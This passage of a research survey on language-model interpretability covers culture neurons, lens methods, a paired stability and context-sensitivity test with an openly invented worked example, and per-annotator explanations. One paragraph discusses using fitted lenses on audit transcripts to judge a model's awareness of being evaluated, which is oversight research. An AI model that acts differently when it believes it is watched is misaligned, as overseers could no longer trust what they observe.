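They applied this to multiple-choice questions about everyday life in 16 countries, with two controls. First, they computed the neurons' scores with the question deleted and only the answer options left, then subtracted these scores to remove neurons that only help with the format. Second, they wrote short stories in which the answer is always a country named in the story, such as where someone did an internship. Answering these questions takes no cultural knowledge, so they discarded the neurons that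 mattered most for them.

Fewer than 1% of the neurons remained, mainly in the early and middle layers. The table shows percent accuracy for two of the six models with no neurons switched off, with the culture neurons switched off, and with the same number of randomly chosen neurons switched off.

| Test | Gemma 3 12B: before | Culture neurons off | Random neurons off | Llama 3.1 8B: before | Culture neurons off | Random neurons off |
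|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday life, new topics | 64.2 | 37.9 | 63.6 | 60.2 | 32.2 | 57.8 |
| Cultural knowledge, 45 countries | 78.1 | 62.0 | 77.3 | 70.5 | 36.9 | 67.3 |
| Etiquette | 58.5 | 52.0 | 57.6 | 47.7 | 37.7 | 43.9 |
| General common sense | 79.7 | 75.1 | 79.2 | 76.7 | 52.0 | 72.8 |
| Recognising paraphrases | 78.0 | 78.7 | 78.2 | 73.9 | 69.4 | 70.5 |

In Gemma, switching off the neurons mostly hurt performance on cultural questions. The researchers used questions about food, sport and working life to choose the neurons, and performance also fell on questions about education, family and holidays. In Llama, performance on common-sense questions fell by almost 25 points, so "culture neurons" is too narrow a name for the ones they switched off. A few of the common-sense questions involve culture, but that seems unlikely to explain a drop of this size.

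The two studies disagree about where culture neurons are. Yamamoto and colleagues tried to reproduce the activation-based result in Gemma 3 12B and could not, and the neurons they found this way had a negligible effect on their tests. They suggest that these neurons mainly respond to token patterns typical of a culture. The studies also used different measures, since one tested how well a model predicts text and the other whether it answers questions correctly. Both findings could hold if upper layers help to produce Danish wording and earlier layers supply facts about Denmark. Yamamoto and colleagues cite evidence that fits this explanation, namely that models convert different languages into a shared form early on and turn the result back into the user's language near the end.

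### Country, language and culture

Yamamoto and colleagues also looked for neurons specific to one country. Switching off the neurons specific to Mexico in Gemma hurt its answers to questions about Mexico most. On average across all six models, Spain was the next most affected country. The pattern was much less clear for etiquette.

Yamamoto and colleagues conclude that these neurons store particular pieces of knowledge. The neurons don't switch the model into a Mexican or Iranian mode. The neuron most specific to Iran helped with only 38% of the questions about Iran that the model answered confidently, and it also helped with questions about Azerbaijan. The top neuron for culture in general helped with 29% of the questions.

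Interventions of this kind remove knowledge, which is easier than steering a model towards it. Switching off neurons for Mexico shows that the model was using them for questions about Mexico, but strengthening them might only add references to Mexico without making an answer more appropriate for a Mexican reader. Yamamoto and colleagues found a practical use for culture neurons during further training. When they trained Gemma on ordinary language tasks, its cultural knowledge declined if they updated the parts with the most culture neurons, but barely changed if they updated parts without any.

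All of Yamamoto and colleagues' culture questions name a country, but many real requests don't. Someone who asks "What should I take to a wedding?" may need to hear about an envelope of cash in Japan or a gift list in Britain, so the model has to default to some country. As with the All-Star question, a heat map can't show this default. Yamamoto and colleagues cite several studies in which models' answers leaned towards the cultures best represented in their mostly English training text. Their method finds neurons that a model uses when the country is given, so it can't explain how the model defaults to one.

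When a prompt doesn't name a country, its language may indicate one. Ying and colleagues, cited by Yamamoto and colleagues, found that models did better on cultural questions when the prompt's language matched the culture. Other work found that this doesn't always hold for languages with little training data, perhaps because models are less proficient in them. Language also doesn't reliably identify a country, since a question in Spanish may come from Madrid, Mexico City or Los Angeles, and one in English from almost anywhere.

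Both methods substitute an easily collected label for culture. Namazifard and Galke's "English" culture covers every country where people write in English. One of Yamamoto and colleagues' tests has the model predict survey answers about values and scores it against the majority answer in each country, so it penalises a model for describing a large minority accurately. In Davani and colleagues' study of offensive language, a person's country accounted for far less of the variation in ratings than individual differences did. A country label may work reasonably well for facts such as the date of a festival. For judgements about what is offensive or polite, a neuron "for Mexico" probably reflects the training text's descriptions of Mexicans, which can include stereotypes.

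### Turning internal activity into text

All these methods need a researcher to choose the senses or countries in advance. Tools that turn the model's activity directly into words avoid this. The logit lens is the simplest of these tools. Fitted lenses first learn from a collection of texts how to convert a middle layer's activity into the form the output stage takes as input. Other tools use a language model to describe the activity in sentences.

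The text used to fit a lens can affect what it shows. He and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-9B a Chinese prompt asking for the capital of the United Kingdom and read the same activity with two lenses. The lens fitted on English text produced "London", and the one fitted on Chinese text produced the city's Chinese name. With Ministral-3-8B, English and Chinese lenses gave different top words on 64% to 100% of prompts, depending on the layer. Two lenses fitted on different texts in the same language gave different top words on only 1% to 10%.

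Part of the evidence that a model thinks in English, whatever language the user writes in, is that lenses turn up English words in the middle layers. This evidence is weak if the lens was fitted on English text. Features were a better guide than words here. In the London example, the same feature contributed most to the top word under both the English and Chinese lenses. Across all cases where the two lenses chose different words, the main feature was the same in 44% for Qwen and about 60% for Ministral.

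A lens's dependence on its fitting texts could also matter for safety work. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) used a fitted lens to analyse transcripts of model audits. He and colleagues suggest testing whether conclusions about a model's awareness of being evaluated change with the fitting texts. They would fit lenses on collections that discuss oversight more or less often, apply them to the same model activity, and compare which features favour one action over another.

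## Testing stability and context sensitivity together

A result is hard to trust if it changes with the text used to fit a lens, but a method that always gives the same result, such as highlighting the first word, can be worse. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2019) makes the general point that a constant explanation is best if the only aim is for the explanation to change as little as possible when the input shifts slightly.

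Real methods can come close to this. Most of the explanations that Basu and Chakraborty found to be worse than random tokens were gradient scores that put the most weight on function words at the start of the sentence. Existing stability measures may give a high score to such a method. For example, a method that gave all its credit to the same position in every text would get a perfect 1 on Sakib and colleagues' score.

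### Building a paired test

The solution is to use Amara and colleagues' idea of sentence pairs to compute two scores, one for edits that should not change the explanation and one for edits that should.

1. Choose a text and one output to explain, such as the model's score for "positive", and keep that output fixed throughout.
2. Write edits that keep the meaning, such as a paraphrase or a spelling variant.
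3. Write edits that change the meaning but alter just as few words. For example, "That beat is sick" becomes "That dog is sick".
4. Explain every version, list the k highest-scoring words in each, and compare each list with the original's.

The scores are then:

overlap = number of words on both lists / k

stability = average overlap for edits that keep the meaning

context sensitivity = 1 − average overlap for edits that change the meaning

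gap = stability + context sensitivity − 1

The gap is the amount by which overlap is higher when the meaning stays the same than when it changes.

The two kinds of edit need to be about the same size, because models react to almost any change in wording. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) showed this for outputs in *Compared to What?*. When they swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. Paraphrasing one sentence instead changed 14.1% of the answers, and the difference was not statistically significant, so the 14.9% alone is not evidence of gender bias. They then re-examined an earlier study of medical decisions by comparing targeted edits with paraphrases that changed a similar share of the tokens, and only 5 of 120 tests showed a significant effect. The method can still detect real effects, since it found a clear gender bias when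 models guessed people's occupations from their biographies.

The same reasoning applies to explanations. If replacing "beat" with "tune" changes a heat map as much as replacing it with "dog", the change caused by "dog" is not evidence of context sensitivity. People should also check the paraphrases, especially if a language model writes them. Van der Ben and colleagues warn that a paraphrasing model and a scoring model may share biases, which would make the results look more stable than they are.

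A third kind of edit keeps the text and changes the stated speaker or community. Whether the explanation should change depends on the task. "Here come the queers" is friendly from the organisers of a Pride march and insulting from a heckler, so the speaker's identity should affect the explanation of whether "queers" is an insult. The writer's nationality, however, shouldn't affect the explanation of whether a film review is positive. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) argues that models should use demographic information only where it is relevant.

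The model may also ignore the statement about the speaker, in which case a faithful explanation will not change. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) tests whether a piece of context influenced an answer by removing it, running the model several times and counting how often the answer stays the same. If the answer nearly always stays the same, the context made no difference. If it rarely does, the context mattered, and cases in between are left undecided. The check is meant for context that argues for a particular answer, so with a speaker statement the researcher would compare the labels with and without it.

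### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers. A researcher tests three methods on "That beat is sick" with k = 1, so each explanation names one word. Four edits keep the meaning by replacing "sick" with "siick", "beat" with "tune", or "That" with "This" or "The". Four others change the meaning by replacing "beat" with "dog", "cat", "horse" or "child". The researcher treats each replacement as the same word as the one it replaced, so that a method can't gain credit for sensitivity just because the edit introduced a new word.

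The constant method always picks the first word, so its overlap is 1 for every edit. The random method picks one of the four words each time, so it matches its original choice a quarter of the time on average. The informative method picks "beat" in the original because that word turns "sick" into praise. It still picks the word for the music after three of the four edits that keep the meaning, but the misspelling makes it switch to "siick". It correctly switches to "sick" for the dog, the cat and the horse, but picks "child" in the last sentence.

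| Method | Overlap, meaning kept | Overlap, meaning changed | Stability | Context sensitivity | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Random | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Informative | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

The constant method has the best stability, and the random method matches the informative one on context sensitivity. Only the informative method has a gap above zero. Any method that ignores the text has an expected gap of zero, because its overlap doesn't depend on the kind of edit.

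The gap also corrects for chance. Two random lists of k words from a text of n words share k/n of their entries on average, so random five-word lists from a seven-word text overlap by 71%. This chance overlap cancels out if all the edited texts have the same length. Zhang and colleagues, who measured how often the top word changed after rewording, also compared the top five words before and after. They divided the number of shared words by the number on either list. The average was about 0.6 for BERT and RoBERTa and 0.85 to 0.89 for the models that generate text. They made no edits designed to change the meaning, so the higher figures could reflect either better explanations or less responsive ones.

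Lists of top words can also miss a change in the sign of a word's score. In the imaginary music model, deleting "sick" from "That beat is sick" lowers the score for "positive" by 0.6, while deleting it from "That dog is sick" might raise the score by the same amount. If both lists include "sick", the word adds to the overlap as if the two explanations agreed. The researcher can avoid this by counting a word as shared only when its score has the same sign in both texts.

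### Matching words after a paraphrase

Unlike replacing a single word, paraphrasing can reorder, split or drop words, so the researcher has to decide which words correspond before comparing their scores. *Word Alignment in the Era of Deep Learning* (2022) describes software that matches identical words first, then words with the same stem, then synonyms, then paraphrases. *Distilling Monolingual and Crosslingual Word-in-Context Representations* (2024) links two words only if each is the other's closest match, then matches the word under study with one of the words left over.

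Matching by elimination works well for slang. If "That beat is sick" is paraphrased as "That beat is brilliant", the identical words pair up and leave "sick" with "brilliant". Software that relies only on similarity might reject that pair, because a fixed vector for "sick" may mostly reflect illness.

Arase, Bao and Yokoi (2023), in *Unbalanced Optimal Transport for Unbalanced Word Alignment*, found that 63.8% of the words in one set of sentence pairs, where one sentence follows from the other, had no counterpart. Their method moves weight from the words of one sentence to those of the other, as Wang and colleagues did when comparing English texts with their translations, but some versions of it can leave part of the weight unmoved. *SimAlign* (2020) leaves a word unmatched if it isn't particularly similar to any word in the other sentence. Whatever the rule, researchers should report how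 much of the score falls on unmatched words, because dropping those words could make two very different explanations look alike.

When a word in one language matches several in another, researchers can add up the scores of those several words, as they do for the pieces of a split word. Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, do this for "8pm", which is "20 Uhr" in German. They measured how well the word scores for English sentence pairs correlated with the scores of the matching words in Bulgarian, German, Spanish and French translations.

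Multiplying the gradient by the input and taking the length of the resulting vector gave the highest correlation, 0.72, while LIME's was 0.04. A method based on the size of each word's internal activity came second at 0.70. Its correlation was the same for both outputs Zaman and Belinkov explained, as expected, because the method doesn't use the output. It would highlight the same words whether the user asked why the model predicted "contradiction" or why it didn't predict "entailment". Zaman and Belinkov's test has no edits that should change the explanation, so this insensitivity doesn't lower the method's score.

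### Published tests with two scores

In *On the Sensitivity and Stability of Model Interpretations in NLP*, Yin, Shi and colleagues (2021) score explanations for both stability and sensitivity. To measure stability, they replace words with synonyms and search for the version whose word ranking differs most from the original's while the model's output stays nearly the same. The score is the rank correlation between the two explanations. To measure sensitivity, they add noise to the vectors of the highest-scoring words and measure how much it takes to change the prediction. Less noise is better because it suggests the method found the words the model depends on. The table shows part of their results for BERT on short film reviews.

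| Method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sensitivity (lower is better) | Stability (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.202 | 0.853 | −0.343 |
| LIME | 0.562 | 0.626 | 0.458 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.420 | 0.711 | 0.729 |
| Plain gradients | 0.371 | 0.546 | 0.850 |
| Yin and colleagues' method | 0.373 | 0.542 | 0.853 |

LIME is best at finding words whose removal changes the output, but its ranking is the least stable of the four non-random methods. Its stability was 0.002 on longer Yelp reviews. The random baseline's stability is negative because the search always picks the worst match.

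The sensitivity score may favour Yin and colleagues' own method, since both use the same kind of search for damaging noise. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, showed this risk in deletion tests. They could make any of three attribution methods score best by changing how the test altered the text, because each method did well when the test resembled it.

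Sensitivity to noise also differs from context sensitivity, because noise doesn't turn one reading into another. Another of Yin and colleagues' experiments comes closer to testing context sensitivity. In "I saw a cat with a telescope", "with a telescope" describes the seeing, but if "tail" replaces "telescope", the phrase describes the cat. They took 100 sentences with this kind of ambiguity and checked how high each method ranked the noun that determines what the phrase describes. Gradient methods often ranked it near the top. Yin and colleagues didn't compare explanations before and after swapping the noun, but these sentences would suit such a paired test well because we know in advance which word determines the reading.

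### When the model itself changes

The main difficulty with the paired test is that a paraphrase can change how the model processes a text. A faithful explanation should then change too, but this lowers the method's stability score. Ju and colleagues tested how far a model's evidence can shift while its label stays the same.

The researchers built a two-part model. One part selects about 20% of the words in a film review, and the other labels the review using only those words, so they know which words the label depends on. They then replaced about 10% of the words in each review with synonyms, searching for versions that kept the label but changed the selection as much as possible. For 31.8% of the reviews, they found a version in which the model selected entirely different words, even when synonyms counted as the same word. When they replaced 20% of the words, the share was 50.5%.

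These figures are worst cases because the search was for worst cases. A model that has to select a fifth of the words may also switch between equally good cues more easily than an ordinary model. But the figures show that a model can give near-identical texts the same label for different reasons.

Comparing only cases with the same label, as Zhang and colleagues did, therefore solves only part of the problem. Ju and colleagues point out that with two labels, even random reasoning would give the same label half the time, and they suggest also leaving out low-confidence predictions. Yin and colleagues use a stricter test, requiring that the output score barely changes, but a model can reach the same probability through different readings, as it can with garden-path sentences.

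Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, measure how much an explanation changes relative to changes in the input, the model's internal activity or its output. The comparison with internal activity is the most useful for ambiguity, because the activity at "bank" can differ between a river and a lender even when the label is the same. But the activity also changes in ways that don't affect the output, which can make an unstable method look better than it is.

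Another option is to test only with changes that have a known effect on the model. *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance* (2023) does this using models with built-in symmetries. Across six datasets, some explanation methods, including a gradient-based version of SHAP, consistently failed to reflect those symmetries. Because the symmetries are built into the models, the failures must come from the explanation methods. Paraphrasing has no such guaranteed effect on a language model.

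Researchers can also use activation patching. They run the model on "That tune is sick" but replace its activity at "tune" with the activity at "beat" from the original sentence. If the output barely changes, the model probably treated the two words alike at that point in the network. This method requires access to the model's internals and checks only one place at a time.

Changing the model through training gives researchers more control. Ju and colleagues suggest making models more resistant to misleading synonym swaps before testing explanation methods on them. The results apply to the strengthened model, which may behave differently from the one in use. Researchers can also train a model on texts where a single word determines the label, so they know which edits should matter. Loncour and colleagues did this with "John" and "James". Such a model is useful for checking an explanation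 method, but it is a poor guide to irony or slang.

The same difficulty affects context sensitivity. If the model reads "sick" as illness in both the music sentence and the dog sentence, a faithful explanation may barely change, and a low gap correctly describes the model. Running several attribution methods on the same model and edits helps tell the two problems apart. If only one method's explanation changes after a paraphrase, that method is the more likely cause. If they all change, the model probably processed the paraphrase differently, although methods with similar biases could also fail together.

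### Smoothing and averaging explanations

The simplest way to make an explanation more stable is to average it with the explanations of nearby inputs. In the version Yeh and colleagues describe, closer inputs count for more:

smoothed score = Σ (weight of nearby input × its score) / Σ weights

They measure infidelity as the average squared difference between the change in output that the scores predict and the change that actually occurs. In most of their experiments, moderate smoothing reduced both infidelity and the explanation's sensitivity to small shifts in the input. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) notes that smoothing is guaranteed to improve faithfulness under some assumptions but can also reduce it drastically.

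Smoothing is riskier for text because changing one word can change the meaning. If nearby inputs are sentences that differ by one word, "That beat is sick" is as close to "That dog is sick" as it is to "That tune is sick". With the numbers from the music example, "sick" scores +0.6 in the beat sentence and −0.6 in the dog sentence, which average to 0. The heat map would leave the word blank in both sentences, although it matters in both. If every sentence in the group received the same averaged map, the method's output would vary no more with context than that of a method that always highlights the first word, and its gap would be zero.

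It is safer to average explanations only over edits that people have judged to keep the meaning. The average still hides how explanations differ between paraphrases, just as averaging over equivalent models hides how explanations differ between models. Showing the individual explanations, or at least how widely each word's score varies, avoids this.

### Explanations for different annotators

Averaging over readers loses information in the same way, so some researchers model readers separately. *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection* (2024) distinguishes models of individual annotators, groups of annotators and the overall distribution of labels. It notes that models of individuals usually have too few labels per person to learn from.

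Most of this work predicts labels. Sarumi, Welch and Braun (2026), in *Fine-Grained Perspectives*, also generate a written reason for each annotator's label, using the labels and reasons from VariErr. Their classifier combines three vectors, one for the sentence pair, one learned for the annotator, and one for the annotator's gender, age, nationality and education. They test two ways of generating the reason. The first prompts a text-generating model with the sentences, a description of the annotator and the classifier's probabilities. The second, called the bridge, also feeds the classifier's internal values into the text-generating model.

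| System | Label F1 | Word overlap with the annotator's reason | Similarity in meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier classifier, no reasons | 70.5 | – | – |
| Prompt only | 92.3 | 24.5 | 51.0 |
| Bridge | 93.9 | 24.0 | 53.4 |

Sarumi and colleagues conclude that learning to explain greatly improves label prediction, but the source of the gain is unclear. They froze the classifier while training the bridge, so this training can't have improved the classifier. The training prompts also contained each annotator's correct labels, which would inflate the scores if any remained at test time.

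The reasons don't always fit the predictions either. In one example, the classifier gave "neutral" the highest probability, 0.55. The generated reason was that information technology, "not the financial sector", explains the growth, which supports "contradiction" instead.

The study calls its comparison of generated and human reasons a test of faithfulness, but similarity to a person's reason is closer to plausibility. The study also reports only how similar each generated reason is to the same annotator's reason. A control similar to the paired test would also compare it with the other annotators' reasons. If the generated reason resembled those just as closely, the system wouldn't have captured that annotator's perspective.

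The data also can't show much about culture. The four annotators were three Chinese master's students and a German postdoctoral researcher, and the test set had only 50 sentence pairs. With the bridge, similarity in meaning was highest for the German annotator (59.6) and ranged from 45.8 to 55.2 for the others. The difference could reflect writing style as easily as background. Sarumi and colleagues did no significance tests because the sample was so small, and they describe the patterns as indicative only.

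### What to report

A single heat map or average score leaves out most of what a reader needs to judge it. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attribution scores, based on assumptions such as the baseline and what replaces a missing word. For a paired test, researchers should also report k, the alignment rule, the number of words each edit changed and the readings the edits cover.

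Results should include a measure of spread. Zhang and colleagues repeatedly resampled their pairs of original and reworded texts, keeping each pair together, and reported the range that contained 95% of the results. The same procedure would work for the gap. Repeating the test with several training seeds and attribution methods shows whether the result depends on one model or method, and reporting each separately reveals failures that a good average could hide.

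Comparing explanations with random ones is just as important. Basu and Chakraborty applied raw comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores, and their own random-baseline test, to 120 set-ups in which models reasoned step by step. On comprehensiveness, the results of the two approaches differed in 44% of cases. In 92% of those cases, the raw score was favourable and the random-baseline result was not. Removing almost any step damaged the output, so even poor explanations looked faithful.

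Where readers disagree about a text, each group needs its own result. National groups may be a poor choice, since regional differences in judgements of offensiveness were small compared with individual ones. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) reviews other evidence on hate speech, in which gender, age, education and sexual orientation did not predict disagreement well on their own. Race did in one study, where people's opinions on whether toxic online content is a problem also greatly helped predict their labels. Asking participants about relevant attitudes may therefore produce more useful groups than asking only where they live.

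Groups can disagree about which half of the test an edit belongs to. Suppose "She wore white to the funeral" becomes "She wore black to the funeral", and the explanations for the two sentences have an overlap of 0.2. For readers who consider both colours proper mourning dress, the meaning is essentially the same, so the overlap counts as a stability of 0.2. For readers who consider white disrespectful, the meaning has changed, so it counts as a context sensitivity of 0.8. The same explanations score poorly for the first group and well for the second, and a pooled score would represent neither result.
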